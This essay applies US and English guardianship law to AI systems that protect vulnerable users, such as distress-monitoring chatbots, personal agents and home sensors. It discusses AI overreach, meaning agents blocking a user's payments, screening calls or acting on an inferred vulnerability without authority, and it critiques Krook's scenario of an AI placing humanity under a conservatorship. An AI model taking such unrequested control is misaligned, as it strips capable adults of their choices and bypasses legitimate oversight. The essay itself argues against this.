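# Limiting the Mandate of AI Systems That Protect a Vulnerable Person

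## Guardians, protective AI systems and the problem of limits

A guardian is someone a court appoints to make personal decisions for another adult, such as where to live and which medical treatment to accept. A conservator does the same for money and property. Both roles exist because some people, such as those with advanced dementia or a serious head injury, cannot make certain decisions themselves. AI systems have begun to do parts of the same work without being appointed by a court. Some monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, some detect changes in an older person's daily routine, and some handle a user's email and purchases.

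A protective AI is an AI system that someone has given the task of keeping a particular user from harm, or that acts as though it had that task. The protected person is that user or, in guardianship, the adult under a guardian. The system's mandate is what it may do, to whom, on what grounds and for how long. The surrounding people are relatives, friends, carers and anyone else a protective act affects.

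A mandate that is too narrow leaves the protected person exposed to harms such as fraud or falls, while one that is too wide takes away choices the person could still make and can cut off people around them who have done nothing wrong. Overreach is the use of a protector's power beyond what the person's need justifies, and it can result from caution and good intentions as well as greed. Guardianship law has had to decide how much power a protector should have in individual cases, so it offers tests for protective AI systems.

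### How a court appoints a guardian

According to the US Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview*, a court may find that an adult needs a guardian when the adult cannot make critical personal or financial decisions alone, has no other arrangement in place, such as a power of attorney, and would face a risk of substantial harm to themselves or their money without the court's help.

The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* uses an imagined case to describe how a court appoints a guardian. First, anyone worried about the adult, such as a relative, a hospital or a protective-services agency, can file a petition, a form that asks the court to appoint a guardian. The adult must then receive written notice, typically 14 days before the hearing, with a warning that they may lose rights. Several states provide the adult with a lawyer in every case, and others only in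 some. The lawyer's job is to argue for what the adult wants. A court investigator, who is supposed to be neutral, interviews the adult, checks whether the home is safe and may report on whether something less than guardianship would be enough. The judge can also order a clinical evaluation. At the hearing each party may present evidence, and in most states the judge can appoint a guardian only on clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in ordinary civil cases.

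Much of this depends on capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, with help if needed. Capacity varies by decision, so someone may be able to choose a doctor but not manage a share portfolio. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself show that a person needs a guardian. The National Center on Elder Abuse also points out that an adult with strong support is more likely to have the capacity a decision requires.

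In some courtrooms, the procedure is weaker in practice than on paper. Uncontested hearings may be brief. The National Center on Elder Abuse's warning signs include an adult who is absent from the hearing or has no lawyer, a judge with little training in guardianship, and a capacity report too short to support the order. Anyone comparing a protective AI with a guardian should consider this uneven practice as well as the ideal.

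### What the adult loses and what the guardian owes

In a full, or plenary, guardianship, the guardian can make virtually all decisions for the adult. In a limited guardianship, the guardian has only the powers listed in the court order, which can also name rights that the adult keeps, such as the right to vote. A guardian of the person may decide where the adult lives, what care they get and who visits them. A guardian of the property, called a conservator in many states, decides about spending, investments, debts and gifts.

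In exchange, the guardian becomes a fiduciary, someone who holds power on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests above their own. The duty covers trust, care and confidentiality. The guardian should start from the adult's own values and wishes and decide as the adult would have decided, which is called substituted judgment. The guardian may turn to best interests only where that is impossible. This means deciding by what the guardian judges good for the adult, with the adult's wishes as one factor. The guardian must also look out for harm from visitors and scammers, so the role has always involved some watch over the people around the adult.

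Guardians also have duties to the court. A guardian who manages money files an inventory of the adult's assets and debts, and then regular accounts. The court may require a bond, a kind of insurance that repays the adult if money goes missing. Guardians generally report once a year, and a judge who finds abuse can fine them, remove them or change the order. Most guardians are relatives or others close to the adult. The rest are professionals, charities, companies or public agencies, and private guardians generally take their fees from the adult's assets. The Department of Justice calls guardianship "a double-edged sword" because it can stop the exploitation of an older person but can also enable it.

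### Measures short of guardianship

Because guardianship removes rights, state laws treat it as a last resort. The court has to ask whether a less restrictive alternative exists. The least restrictive alternative is the measure that meets the need while taking away the fewest rights.

Several of these alternatives don't require a judge. While still able to, a person can sign a power of attorney, which lets an agent they choose handle their finances, or a similar document for health care. A trust can hold their property. A government agency can name a representative payee to receive and spend a person's benefits. Supported decision-making transfers no power. A helper explains the options and helps the person communicate, but the person still decides.

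A protective arrangement falls between these private measures and a guardianship. It is a single court order that meets one need, such as approval of one medical treatment, without appointing a guardian. Protective arrangements feature prominently in the 2017 Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a model statute that states such as Maine and Washington have adopted with changes.

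Technology is already used in some less restrictive alternatives to guardianship. In its brief, the National Center on Elder Abuse imagines a daughter petitioning for guardianship of Gloria, an 86-year-old widow with dementia who is malnourished and whose bank card has gone missing. The Center suggests that if Gloria's dementia is mild, she might still meet her basic needs with her daughter's support, direct deposit and medication reminders. A protective AI could do much more than remind her to take her medication, and the best argument for having one is that it might keep someone like Gloria out of guardianship altogether. That argument holds only as long as the system restricts her less than a guardian would.

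### Protective AI systems in late 2026

Chatbots that monitor users for distress have the narrowest mandates. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional safety feature that OpenAI began offering to adult users on 7 May 2026. The user names one adult, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decides whether to notify the contact. The notice gives the general reason but includes no transcript. The mandate therefore has one ground for acting, one permitted act and one recipient, whom the user chooses and can remove at any time.

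Personal agents have far wider access but, so far, no official task of protecting anyone. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them on 2 December to those paying $20. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse by making its Dots agentic* that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user connects. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a Dot can fill in saved passwords with permission, but that the user approves every purchase.

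AI systems are gaining access to people's bank accounts and phones separately. iAfrica, a news site, reported a preview in which US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan can link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and ask questions about their spending. In November 2026, *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android, with ability to make calls* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported signs that OpenAI was testing an Android version of ChatGPT that could place calls, handle text messages and view the screen. OpenAI had not released those functions.

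OpenAI sells Dots as a convenience. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill among the uses. Catching an unexpected series of transfers to a relative takes much the same access and monitoring, so an agent can gradually take on protective work without anyone having set a mandate for it.

Care assistants for older people monitor them at home. On 2 November 2026, Schlosser (2026), in *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families when an aging*, described one built by Michael Nassirian, a former Microsoft executive. It uses motion sensors, not cameras, to tell relatives when an ageing parent's routine changes. Nassirian's mother-in-law had hurt herself in a fall and told no one. Her fall is a good argument for the product, but it also shows the difficulty of setting limits, because an adult who keeps a fall to herself may have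 reasons for doing so.

Other devices can summon help themselves. ElliQ is a tabletop companion robot that New York's Office for the Aging has given to some older residents. When one resident fell and called out, the device dialled her neighbour and then her daughter in another state, according to Fortune (2023). The resident was shaken but unharmed. Among US caregivers, the share using remote monitoring, which includes apps, wearable devices and video, rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in 2025, according to survey figures in Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home*.

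### How a protective AI differs from a guardian

A judge appoints a guardian after someone files a petition, sends notice and shows that the person lacks capacity. A protective AI requires none of these steps. Someone can turn it on from a settings page, or a relative can plug in a sensor. The AI gets much less legal power than a guardian, because the user of a Dot keeps every right to spend, sign and refuse. Its practical effect can still be close to a guardian's. If one agent handles all of a person's mail and calls, the person may never see a letter it files away, and then has little chance to use their right to answer it. The system is easier to leave than a guardianship because the user can switch it off without asking a court, but a user whose memory is failing may not remember that the switch exists.

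Protective AI systems also watch a person differently from a human guardian. Even a conscientious guardian knows the adult through visits, calls and paperwork, while a home sensor or an agent with access to an inbox collects information all day. This is how a sensor can find someone on the floor at three in the morning. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, argue that the benefit and the loss of privacy have the same source, because a household agent needs detailed data on routines, behaviour and even emotional states to give timely help unasked. Their paper surveys other work and does not measure how much such monitoring harms older users, but the conflict they describe follows from how the systems operate. It also affects other people, because when an agent reads someone's inbox, anyone who writes to that person has their messages read too, usually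 without knowing it.

A judge who misreads a family harms that family, but a flaw in a single AI design can affect millions of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people use an agent with an exploitation alert, and that 1 per cent of them are being exploited. The alert fires for 95 per cent of the victims and, by mistake, for 2 per cent of everyone else. It then flags 9,500 people correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so about two alerts in three cast suspicion on someone without cause. Scale also has an advantage, because a company can run a design through thousands of test cases before release and repair a fault for every user at once, and a court can do neither with its guardians.

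A guardian owes loyalty to one adult and answers to a court for it. The company behind a protective AI has subscribers, costs and legal exposure of its own, and no appointment order obliges it to put the user's interests above these. It can also change the system without asking anyone, whereas a guardian cannot hand the work to a cheaper substitute on their own authority. Forlini reported that in November 2026 OpenAI began to route some Dots tasks to models that need less computing power than its most capable one. The change may well have made no difference to users, or even improved the service.

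### The case of Ruth

Ruth, an invented person, is 79, has mild dementia and lives alone. Her AI agent reads her email, pays her bills and can screen her calls, which makes it slightly more capable than similar products on sale in December 2026. She deals with a bank and a clinic. No court has appointed a guardian or conservator for her.

Ruth's nephew keeps asking her for money. His requests would look much the same in her inbox whether he was draining her savings or had lost his job and she was glad to help. Nobody has assessed whether she can still make decisions about gifts like these. Her AI agent already has the access it would need to hold back a payment or block his calls.

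## Deciding whether protection is needed and who may authorise it

Ruth's agent may hold back a payment to her nephew only if she needs protection from her decision to pay him and someone with the authority to do so has assigned the agent that role. Courts consider need first. An adult who doesn't meet the legal threshold for protection keeps the right to make every decision, however willing and competent the would-be protector is.

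### The threshold for appointing a guardian

The Maine Legislature's *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult*, section 5-301 of the state's probate code, lists what a judge must find before appointing a guardian. The judge first asks whether the adult can meet essential requirements for physical health, safety or self-care. Losing money to a persuasive relative does not by itself show that they can't if they still have food, medicine and a safe home. Financial matters have a separate procedure, and the judge can treat a guardianship petition as a request for a conservator instead.

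The judge then looks for the cause of the unmet need, which must be that the adult can't receive and evaluate information, or make or communicate decisions, even with suitable services, technology or supported decision-making. Someone who lives in a cold house because they can't afford heating has an unmet need but not this inability. Someone who can follow a hospital letter once a helper or a program has put it into plain words doesn't have the inability either.

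Next, the judge must find that neither a protective arrangement nor any other less restrictive alternative would meet the adult's needs, and that the appointment is "necessary or desirable" for meeting them. "Desirable" is a loose word, but it can't replace the other findings, and the judge needs clear and convincing evidence for each one.

The Maine Legislature's *Maine Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship and Protective Proceedings*, which contains section 5-301, requires the court investigator to report which everyday tasks the adult already manages, which they could manage with more support or technology, and which they cannot manage. Maine also requires a medical examination in every case, though the adult may decline it. If the petition succeeds, the guardian gets only the powers that the adult's demonstrated needs require, and a judge who orders a full guardianship must explain why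 a limited one would not be enough.

Technology can give a court two reasons to refuse a guardianship petition. The adult may be able to make decisions with its help, and the statute lists "appropriate technological assistance" among the less restrictive alternatives. An agent that explains Ruth's letters and pays her bills on time is therefore a reason not to appoint a guardian. But the same provisions require support to give "adequate protection" and let the judge consider how well existing support has worked. A record of losses that the agent failed to prevent could help a petitioner argue that she needs a guardian.

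### The right to make an unwise decision

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, opens by requiring everyone to assume that an adult can make a decision until someone establishes otherwise. Before treating an adult as unable to decide, people must take all practicable steps to help them do so. The Act's official notes include the examples of finding a setting where the adult feels comfortable and bringing in an expert to help them express their views. Nobody may treat an adult as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.

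The word "merely" still allows an unwise decision to prompt questions about capacity. If a careful saver starts sending money to strangers, that is a good reason to find out whether she understands what she is doing, but it doesn't show that she lacks that understanding. A protective AI could easily confuse a bad choice with an inability to choose, because it sees the transfers but may have no information about her reasons for making them.

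The English test for incapacity is functional because it concerns what a person can do when making a particular decision. A person is unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. Failing at any one of these is enough, but the Act's standard for each is low. Understanding an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as understanding the information, and remembering it for a short time can be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. The inability must also result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the working of the mind or brain.

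A person's age, appearance or medical condition cannot by itself establish incapacity. A rule based on diagnosis would be simpler to apply, but it would take decisions away from people with mild dementia who can still make them, and it would miss someone with no diagnosis who is confused for a week because of an infection. *Balancing Protection and Autonomy* (Mars, Marnfeldt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a decision from carrying it out. A woman with poor sight may know which bills she wants to pay but be unable to read the form. An agent that fills in the form for her needs no authority over her, because she has already made the decision.

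US practice often falls short of this. Mars and colleagues report that the capacity forms clinicians complete for courts often focus on diagnosis rather than practical abilities. With Justice Department funding, their group developed a worksheet for judges to review an adult's retained abilities, preferences and possible less restrictive measures. A pilot in 51 courts found gains in judges' confidence, objectivity and consistency. It is harder to know whether their rulings also became more accurate, because judges can agree with one another and still be wrong about the person.

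English courts decide capacity on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than Maine's. The lower standard is easier to defend because the English question is so narrow. According to the official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the question concerns one matter at one time, and a loss of capacity may be partial, temporary or fluctuating. A guardianship, by contrast, can take away decisions that nobody has yet faced. A label such as "lacks capacity" stored by an AI system therefore means very little unless it also records which decision was assessed and when.

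### Why better judgment gives no authority

In both legal systems, the test is whether the adult meets a minimum standard, not whether the guardian would choose better. An AI system may well pick a better savings account than Ruth, or recognise a scam that she misses. If that were enough to give it authority, any sufficiently skilled adviser could take over almost anyone's affairs. The AI's mandate would also grow with each new model, even though Ruth had not changed.

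In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to all of humanity. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in people's interests. As it comes to outperform them, people hand over more decisions, until those who choose for themselves must accept a worse life. Krook compares the result to placing the human race under a conservatorship and writes that the AI would be "entirely justified" in doing so, because people would make worse decisions.

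Krook then argues that people should refuse. One example is a self-driving car, programmed to prevent harm, that won't take its passenger to a friend's birthday party because it is raining. Another is the singer Britney Spears, who spent 13 years under a conservatorship while continuing to tour. Krook holds that even if an AI improved people's finances, careers and relationships, the loss of freedom would appear to cancel the gains.

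The comparison conveys well what it is like to lose control of one's life. It is less accurate about when a conservatorship is justified, because it leaves out the requirement that a person be unable to make a decision, not just worse at it than a machine. Most of the people in Krook's scenario could still understand, weigh and communicate their choices, at least at the start, so the AI would have no case for authority over them. Krook's reply also goes further than guardianship law. If nothing could compensate for lost autonomy, as the paper assumes, it would be hard to justify any guardianship, which is close to what some disability-rights advocates argue. The law has a narrower reason for refusing the AI, which is that a capable adult is entitled to weigh their own welfare against other things.

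Krook's claim that people lose the skills they hand over raises a harder problem. Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. These are office workers' own reports, so they are weak evidence about dementia or legal capacity. But if years of delegation left Ruth unable to follow her own finances, her agent would have helped create the inability that could justify putting someone else in charge. Maine's statute requires a guardian to encourage the adult to take part in decisions and to develop or regain capacity, as far as is reasonably feasible. An AI that did everything for Ruth because it was quicker would fail that duty.

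The threshold can also exclude people who are being manipulated. Mars and colleagues note that courts increasingly hear cases in which manipulation has subverted someone's decisions, whether or not the person was vulnerable beforehand. An adult with no impairment who trusts a fraudster may pass every part of the capacity test and still lose their savings. A protective AI can still point out the signs of fraud or suggest waiting until tomorrow, because doing so leaves the decision to the person.

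### Where an AI's authority could come from

Ruth's own consent, given while she has capacity, is the most straightforward source of authority. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works this way. Ruth could also tell her agent to hold any transfer above $500 for a day. Her consent can authorise only what she could do herself, so it covers delaying her own transfers and declining her own calls, but not searching her nephew's accounts. If she later objects to a hold and her capacity is in doubt, the presumption of capacity favours her objection.

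A power of attorney is a more formal kind of advance consent. In England, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the person must have capacity when signing a lasting power of attorney, someone must register the document, and the person can revoke it while they still have capacity. The holder must be an adult individual or, for property only, a trust corporation, so an AI system cannot hold one. A niece who holds one could use an AI to help her, but the AI would have no more power than she does. She may make decisions about Ruth's personal welfare only if Ruth lacks the capacity to make them, or if the niece reasonably believes that Ruth does. She may make gifts to relatives only if they are of reasonable value and for customary occasions such as birthdays. Neither she nor the AI would have the power to empty a savings account to help the nephew.

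Parents have authority over children because of the children's age, and it ends when the children grow up. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the parental-controls link ends when an account becomes an adult one, and a parent who wants to restore it must send an invitation, which the new adult can refuse. But a grown child who installs a sensor in a parent's kitchen has no authority over the parent simply by being family. In Maine, kinship affects only the order in which a judge considers possible guardians, and someone the adult has nominated comes before the adult's spouse and children.

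English law lets carers act informally. A carer who takes reasonable steps to establish whether someone has capacity, and reasonably believes both that they lack it and that the act is in their best interests, has the same protection from liability as if the person had consented. This protection covers acts of care or treatment but doesn't excuse negligence. An alert from an AI might prompt a carer to act, but on its own it is weak support for a reasonable belief, and the carer would still have to talk to the person.

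A court can grant the widest powers, but it would have difficulty granting them to an AI. The Maine Legislature's definition of a "person" who may serve as guardian includes businesses and other legal entities, but software is not a legal entity. The company behind the software could in principle apply, but Maine bars the appointment of anyone who provides paid services to the adult, unless they are related or the judge finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are the best qualified candidate available and that appointing them is in the adult's best interest. This rule clearly covers a subscription service. A free service funded by advertising might not be covered, though its conflict of interest could be just as serious. A human guardian could still use an AI for particular tasks. Maine guardians must notify the people named in the court order when they delegate decisions about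 major medical treatment or where the adult lives, and a guardian who left such decisions to software ought to do the same.

Controlling a product doesn't give a company authority over its users. OpenAI can refuse to let an agent carry out certain transactions, just as a shop can decline to sell something, but that doesn't entitle it to decide whether Ruth helps her nephew. If the agent handles all her payments and she has forgotten how to use the bank's website, however, a refusal has the same effect as a veto. A company that designs such refusals should make sure that the user has another way to act.

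The weakest basis is the system's own inference that a user is vulnerable. The inference is evidence, and it may be a good reason to ask Ruth a question or suggest that she see someone, but it doesn't give the system any authority.

### Inferred status and age prediction

AI companies already act on one kind of inferred status, age. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate teen experience that such users have entered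 automatically since August.

This can happen to an adult who gave a correct date of birth and has used the adult version before. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the adult can return to that version by sending a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company that deletes them within seven days. The same page says verification isn't available on every account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who had to provide more personal details because a system had misjudged them.

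Whatever the error rate, the default reverses the legal presumption of capacity, because users are restricted when there is doubt and have to prove they are adults. There is a reasonable case for this with age, since the law treats children differently as a class, the restrictions leave most of the service usable, and a passport can correct a mistake. OpenAI's early plan, *Building towards age prediction*, went further and mentioned possibly involving law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress among under-18s, which is much harder to undo.

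A similar default for dementia would be far worse. Ruth could not upload a document to prove that she can manage her money. She would have to undergo an assessment or persuade the company that had restricted her, whereas in court the burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted to restrict her. Her vulnerability may also be temporary. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to distressed users, treats vulnerability as arising from a situation rather than as a stable trait. A permanent flag on an account would continue to mark someone as vulnerable after a single bad month had passed.

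A protective AI often doesn't need to infer a disability. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a small study of what people tell AI assistants about disability, found that participants disclosed what they needed rather than naming a condition. None of them wanted the assistant to ask profiling questions. The paper treats an inferred disability as a disclosure the person never made, and recommends that assistants respond to stated needs. If Ruth asks for shorter explanations, her agent can give them without deciding whether she has dementia. This also fits the functional test, under which an explanation she can follow may enable her to make the decision.

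### Emergencies

Some harms can happen before a court has time to hold a hearing. Maine judges can appoint an emergency guardian if doing so is likely to prevent substantial harm to the adult's health, safety or welfare, nobody else appears to have the authority and willingness to act, and there is reason to believe that grounds for an ordinary guardianship may exist. "Reason to believe" is a much lower standard than clear and convincing evidence, and the judge can proceed without a medical evaluation if the petitioner has good cause for not submitting one.

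In return, the Maine Legislature limits the emergency guardian to the powers listed in the order and to a term of no more than 60 days, which the judge may extend once, by up to 120 days, if the emergency conditions continue. The petitioner must normally tell the adult and close relatives in advance. If waiting for a hearing would expose the adult to substantial harm, the judge can appoint the guardian first, but must then notify the adult within 48 hours and, if the adult objects, hold a hearing within 14 days of the appointment. The appointment doesn't count as a finding that the adult meets the ordinary threshold.

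The definition of an emergency can still be stretched. In Maine, substantial harm includes a delay in a patient's discharge from hospital while they wait for a guardian. An unnecessary stay is bad for the patient, but the hospital also wants to free the bed, and this wording makes it easier to present that need as an emergency for the patient.

A protective AI could copy most of these limits. It might hold one suspicious transfer for a day, under an instruction Ruth gave earlier, and tell her immediately. If she has an attorney who is reachable, the agent should leave the matter to them, since emergency powers are for cases where nobody else can act. The hold should lapse on its own and not renew each day, because daily renewals would turn it into an emergency guardianship with no end date. The agent also should not record the hold as proof that Ruth lacks capacity, because nobody has assessed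 her capacity.

### Ruth's two decisions

Suppose the nephew asks Ruth for $200 to repair his car. She tells her agent that he needs the car for work, that she doesn't expect the money back and that her pension arrives on Friday. By evening she has forgotten the conversation, but she understood the request, remembered it long enough to weigh it and communicated her choice. If the agent has counted four earlier repairs this year, it can mention them, but it should send the money if she still wants to pay.

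A month later he asks Ruth to borrow $80,000 against her house for a new business. The agent explains the loan in short sentences and tries again the next morning, when she is usually more alert. Both times she says she is happy to help and that the house will be hers whatever happens. She cannot describe what the lender could do if the repayments stopped. If a friend she trusts explains it too and gets the same answer, there is good reason to doubt that she can understand or weigh one of the loan's most important consequences. That doubt is about this loan and gives no grounds for reopening the question of the $200.

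It also does not let the agent decide for her. The conversations are useful evidence for a clinician, but they depend partly on how well the agent explained things. A Maine judge would probably not appoint a guardian either, as long as Ruth is eating properly, living safely at home and keeping up with her bills with the help of technology. A protective arrangement would fit better, because under Maine's statute it can cover a single transaction. Until someone with authority has considered the loan, the agent can decline to submit the application itself. It should tell Ruth that it has declined and why, so she can still take the papers to the bank herself.

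## Choosing the least restrictive measure that works

Instead of declining to submit Ruth's $80,000 loan application, her agent could have warned her and sent it anyway, held it for a day, asked a friend of hers to approve it, or blocked her nephew's calls. In guardianship law, the test for choosing among measures like these is to find the least restrictive alternative. Courts first applied this test to people confined in mental hospitals.

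### From hospital confinement to limited guardianship

In September 1962 a policeman found Catherine Lake, aged 60, wandering the streets of Washington, D.C. Psychiatrists diagnosed a brain disease associated with ageing, and a court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a public mental hospital. She challenged the commitment, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled on her case in *Lake v. Cameron* (1966). A psychiatrist had testified that Lake would not harm others or deliberately harm herself, but that she had once wandered off for about 32 hours. He thought she needed attention more than constant medical supervision, and he had no objection to a nursing home. The judges voted five to four to send the case back. They held that when ill people endanger only themselves, any loss of liberty "should not go beyond what is necessary for their protection".

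The ruling also required the government to look for a milder alternative, because it knew what services the city had and Lake had no means of finding out. The trial judge had left that search to Lake, inviting her to apply again if she could show that another place would take her. The appeals judges suggested checking whether it would be enough for her to have visits from a nurse, day care, a foster home, or an identity card so that the police could take her home. Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, called releasing her, with or without an identity tag, "a piece of unmitigated folly". He also objected that courts are not equipped to survey the alternatives and that Lake had asked only for release.

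In *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), Judge Leonard Walsh of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the suggested alternatives and found that Lake needed constant supervision, which ruled out an identification card, day care and part-time helpers. The hospital's foster homes were unsuitable because she wandered, and there was too little public money for a private nursing home with enough supervision. A milder measure has to be both effective and available, and the court found none for Lake, so she stayed on a closed ward. A door sensor or a location tracker might have added to the options in 1967, although a tracker only helps to find someone who has already left, and strangers had accosted Lake in the street.

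Kohn and English trace how the test moved into guardianship in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships*. Other courts followed *Lake*, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* that a state could not confine someone who was not a danger to themselves or others. Reformers argued that guardianship takes away rights on a similar scale, so the same test should apply. Idaho passed what appears to be the first limited guardianship statute in 1976, and North Carolina followed in 1978. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, added limited guardianship to its model in 1982. By 1987 more than forty states had such laws.

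The Commission had already created another narrow tool in its 1969 model code, which let a court approve a single property transaction, such as a sale or lease, without appointing a conservator. The 2017 uniform act extended these protective arrangements to personal matters, including medical treatment, a move to a particular home and, in some cases, keeping a harmful person away.

### What counts as a less restrictive alternative

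The Maine Legislature adopted the 2017 act's broad definition of a less restrictive alternative as "an approach to meeting an individual's needs that restricts fewer rights" than appointing a guardian or conservator would. The examples include "appropriate technological assistance", a phrase that also appears in the Indiana Statutes' *Less restrictive alternatives* (2026).

Maine's definitions do not explain what makes technology appropriate. *Less Restrictive Alternatives Available Prior to Guardianship* (2024), from the Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office, gives examples such as computer-assisted communication and computer-controlled wheelchairs, then adds any other applied technology that can help a person stay independent. An AI helper that reads Ruth her letters and reminds her of bills fits that description. It would not count as supported decision-making in Maine, which defines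 this as help from one or more persons.

Minnesota's examples all add to what a person can do. An agent that holds back payments reduces it, yet it could still meet Maine's definition, which compares it only with a guardian or conservator. Almost any software restricts a person less than a full guardian would, so meeting the definition is very little guide to what an agent should be allowed to do. Whoever sets the agent's powers also has to compare it with milder versions. If it would hold every payment, for example, they have to compare it with an agent that holds only payments above $500 and one that only explains payments.

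Some rights are outside the comparison. In Maine, even an adult with a full guardian keeps the right to hire a lawyer and to communicate freely with that lawyer and the court. An agent that screens Ruth's calls and mail should have no setting that stops her from hiring a lawyer or communicating with that lawyer or the court.

### Why a foreseen need is not enough

Under the 2017 act, Kohn and English explain, the adult's needs at the time of the appointment limit the powers a court can grant. A judge who expects Alzheimer's disease to progress, or who sincerely believes that wider powers would be good for the adult, still has no authority to grant them. A relative might want Ruth's agent to have every power now because her dementia may well get worse, but the act does not let a court grant powers for that reason.

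In *Matter of Guardianship of Braaten* (1993), the North Dakota Supreme Court reviewed a trial judge's decision to give a woman's father and brother unlimited powers over her care and money, which they had asked to control. Diane Braaten was 38, had a mild intellectual disability and lived in supervised housing, where a trainer helped her for 24 hours a week. She had recently been in hospital twice, the second time after refusing medication and neglecting herself. The guardian ad litem, whom the court had appointed to look into her interests, recommended a guardian for medical matters only and saw no need for a conservator, since her finances were in good hands. The trial judge granted unlimited powers because "future events may necessitate additional intervention", but also praised the family for allowing Diane unusual freedom and urged them to continue. The Supreme Court sent the case back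 with instructions for a limited guardianship.

The trial judge relied on the relatives' restraint to protect Diane's freedom. If they had become stricter, Diane could not have pointed to any limit in the order. Granting powers early also takes away a person's rights immediately, even though the expected decline may come slowly or not at all.

Families can object that returning to court is expensive. Frolik (2002), in *Promoting Judicial Acceptance and Use of Limited Guardianship*, concedes that for someone in steady decline a limited guardianship can seem "almost a cruel joke", because the guardian must keep asking for more power. But Frolik answers that many older people have an incapacity that is stable or worsens very slowly, for example after a stroke. The argument from cost is much weaker for an AI agent, since widening a permission takes minutes and requires no hearing. That ease is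 also dangerous because nobody has to justify the change, so the product should prompt users to state what has changed and who agreed to the new power.

### How often judges use limited guardianship

The few available counts suggest that judges seldom appoint limited guardians. Kohn and English cite a study of guardianships for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in the District of Columbia, where at least 84 per cent of those granted from 2015 through 2017 were full and permanent rather than limited or temporary. A 2014 survey of 4,000 files in ten Iowa counties found that 1 per cent of adult guardianship cases and 2 per cent of conservatorship cases were limited.

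These figures don't show how many of the full orders were wrong. Some adults need a guardian for everything, and court files leave out people who never needed a petition because a relative's help was enough. There is no good national count either, and a Senate committee complained in 2018 that few states could track even the total number of people under guardianship. But in the Iowa survey, 62 per cent of appointments were for intellectual disabilities, against 10 per cent for Alzheimer's disease or dementia. Kohn and English point out that people with intellectual disabilities can generally make at least some decisions with support. That makes a rate of 1 per cent hard to explain by need alone.

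Frolik explains the pattern without assuming bad faith. In an invented example, 85-year-old Mary has early dementia and an income of $20,000 a year. In six months she has spent more than $7,000 on sweepstakes, magazines and similar things, and pledged over $3,000 to charity callers. Her son Ben holds her power of attorney, but she can still use her accounts. He asks to become her guardian so that he can cut off her access and redirect her mail.

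An order covering only Mary's accounts would deal with most of this. Frolik nevertheless thinks a judge might well choose full guardianship. It solves the problem in one hearing, Ben won't have to return to court if Mary gets worse, and her bank can follow his instructions without checking whether he has exceeded his powers. These reasons would apply even if Mary could make her other decisions herself.

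### Making broad powers harder to request

According to Kohn and English, someone seeking a full guardianship in most states can ask for all the powers the law allows, while someone seeking a limited one must list each power. Judges have traditionally faced the same imbalance when writing the order. The 2017 act shifts the extra work to petitioners seeking full guardianship, who must explain why neither a limited guardianship nor a protective arrangement would meet the adult's needs. Every petitioner must also describe the less restrictive alternatives that people have tried or considered and explain why they fall short.

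In Maine, a judge who grants a guardian full powers must justify them with specific findings, and must make a separate finding to remove the person's right to vote or marry. Utah has a similar rule for full guardianships.

The act also makes narrow orders easier to obtain. It includes a sample petition for a limited guardianship, and a judge can order a protective arrangement even if the petitioner asked for a guardian. A protective arrangement takes less court work because it needs no continuing supervision. Kohn and English would go further by using forms. For example, a conservatorship order could include a blank for the amount of money the adult will keep managing, so a judge who wanted to leave nothing would have to write a zero. Frolik proposes ready-made sets of limited powers that petitioners could choose from and adjust.

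Kohn and English, who helped draft the act, say it is too early to know how much it will change. They describe the extra findings as a "speed bump". The 1997 model statute already required petitioners to justify a request for full powers, and a lawyer can paste the same justification into every petition. The forms and protective arrangements may matter more, because they save work for people who are short of time.

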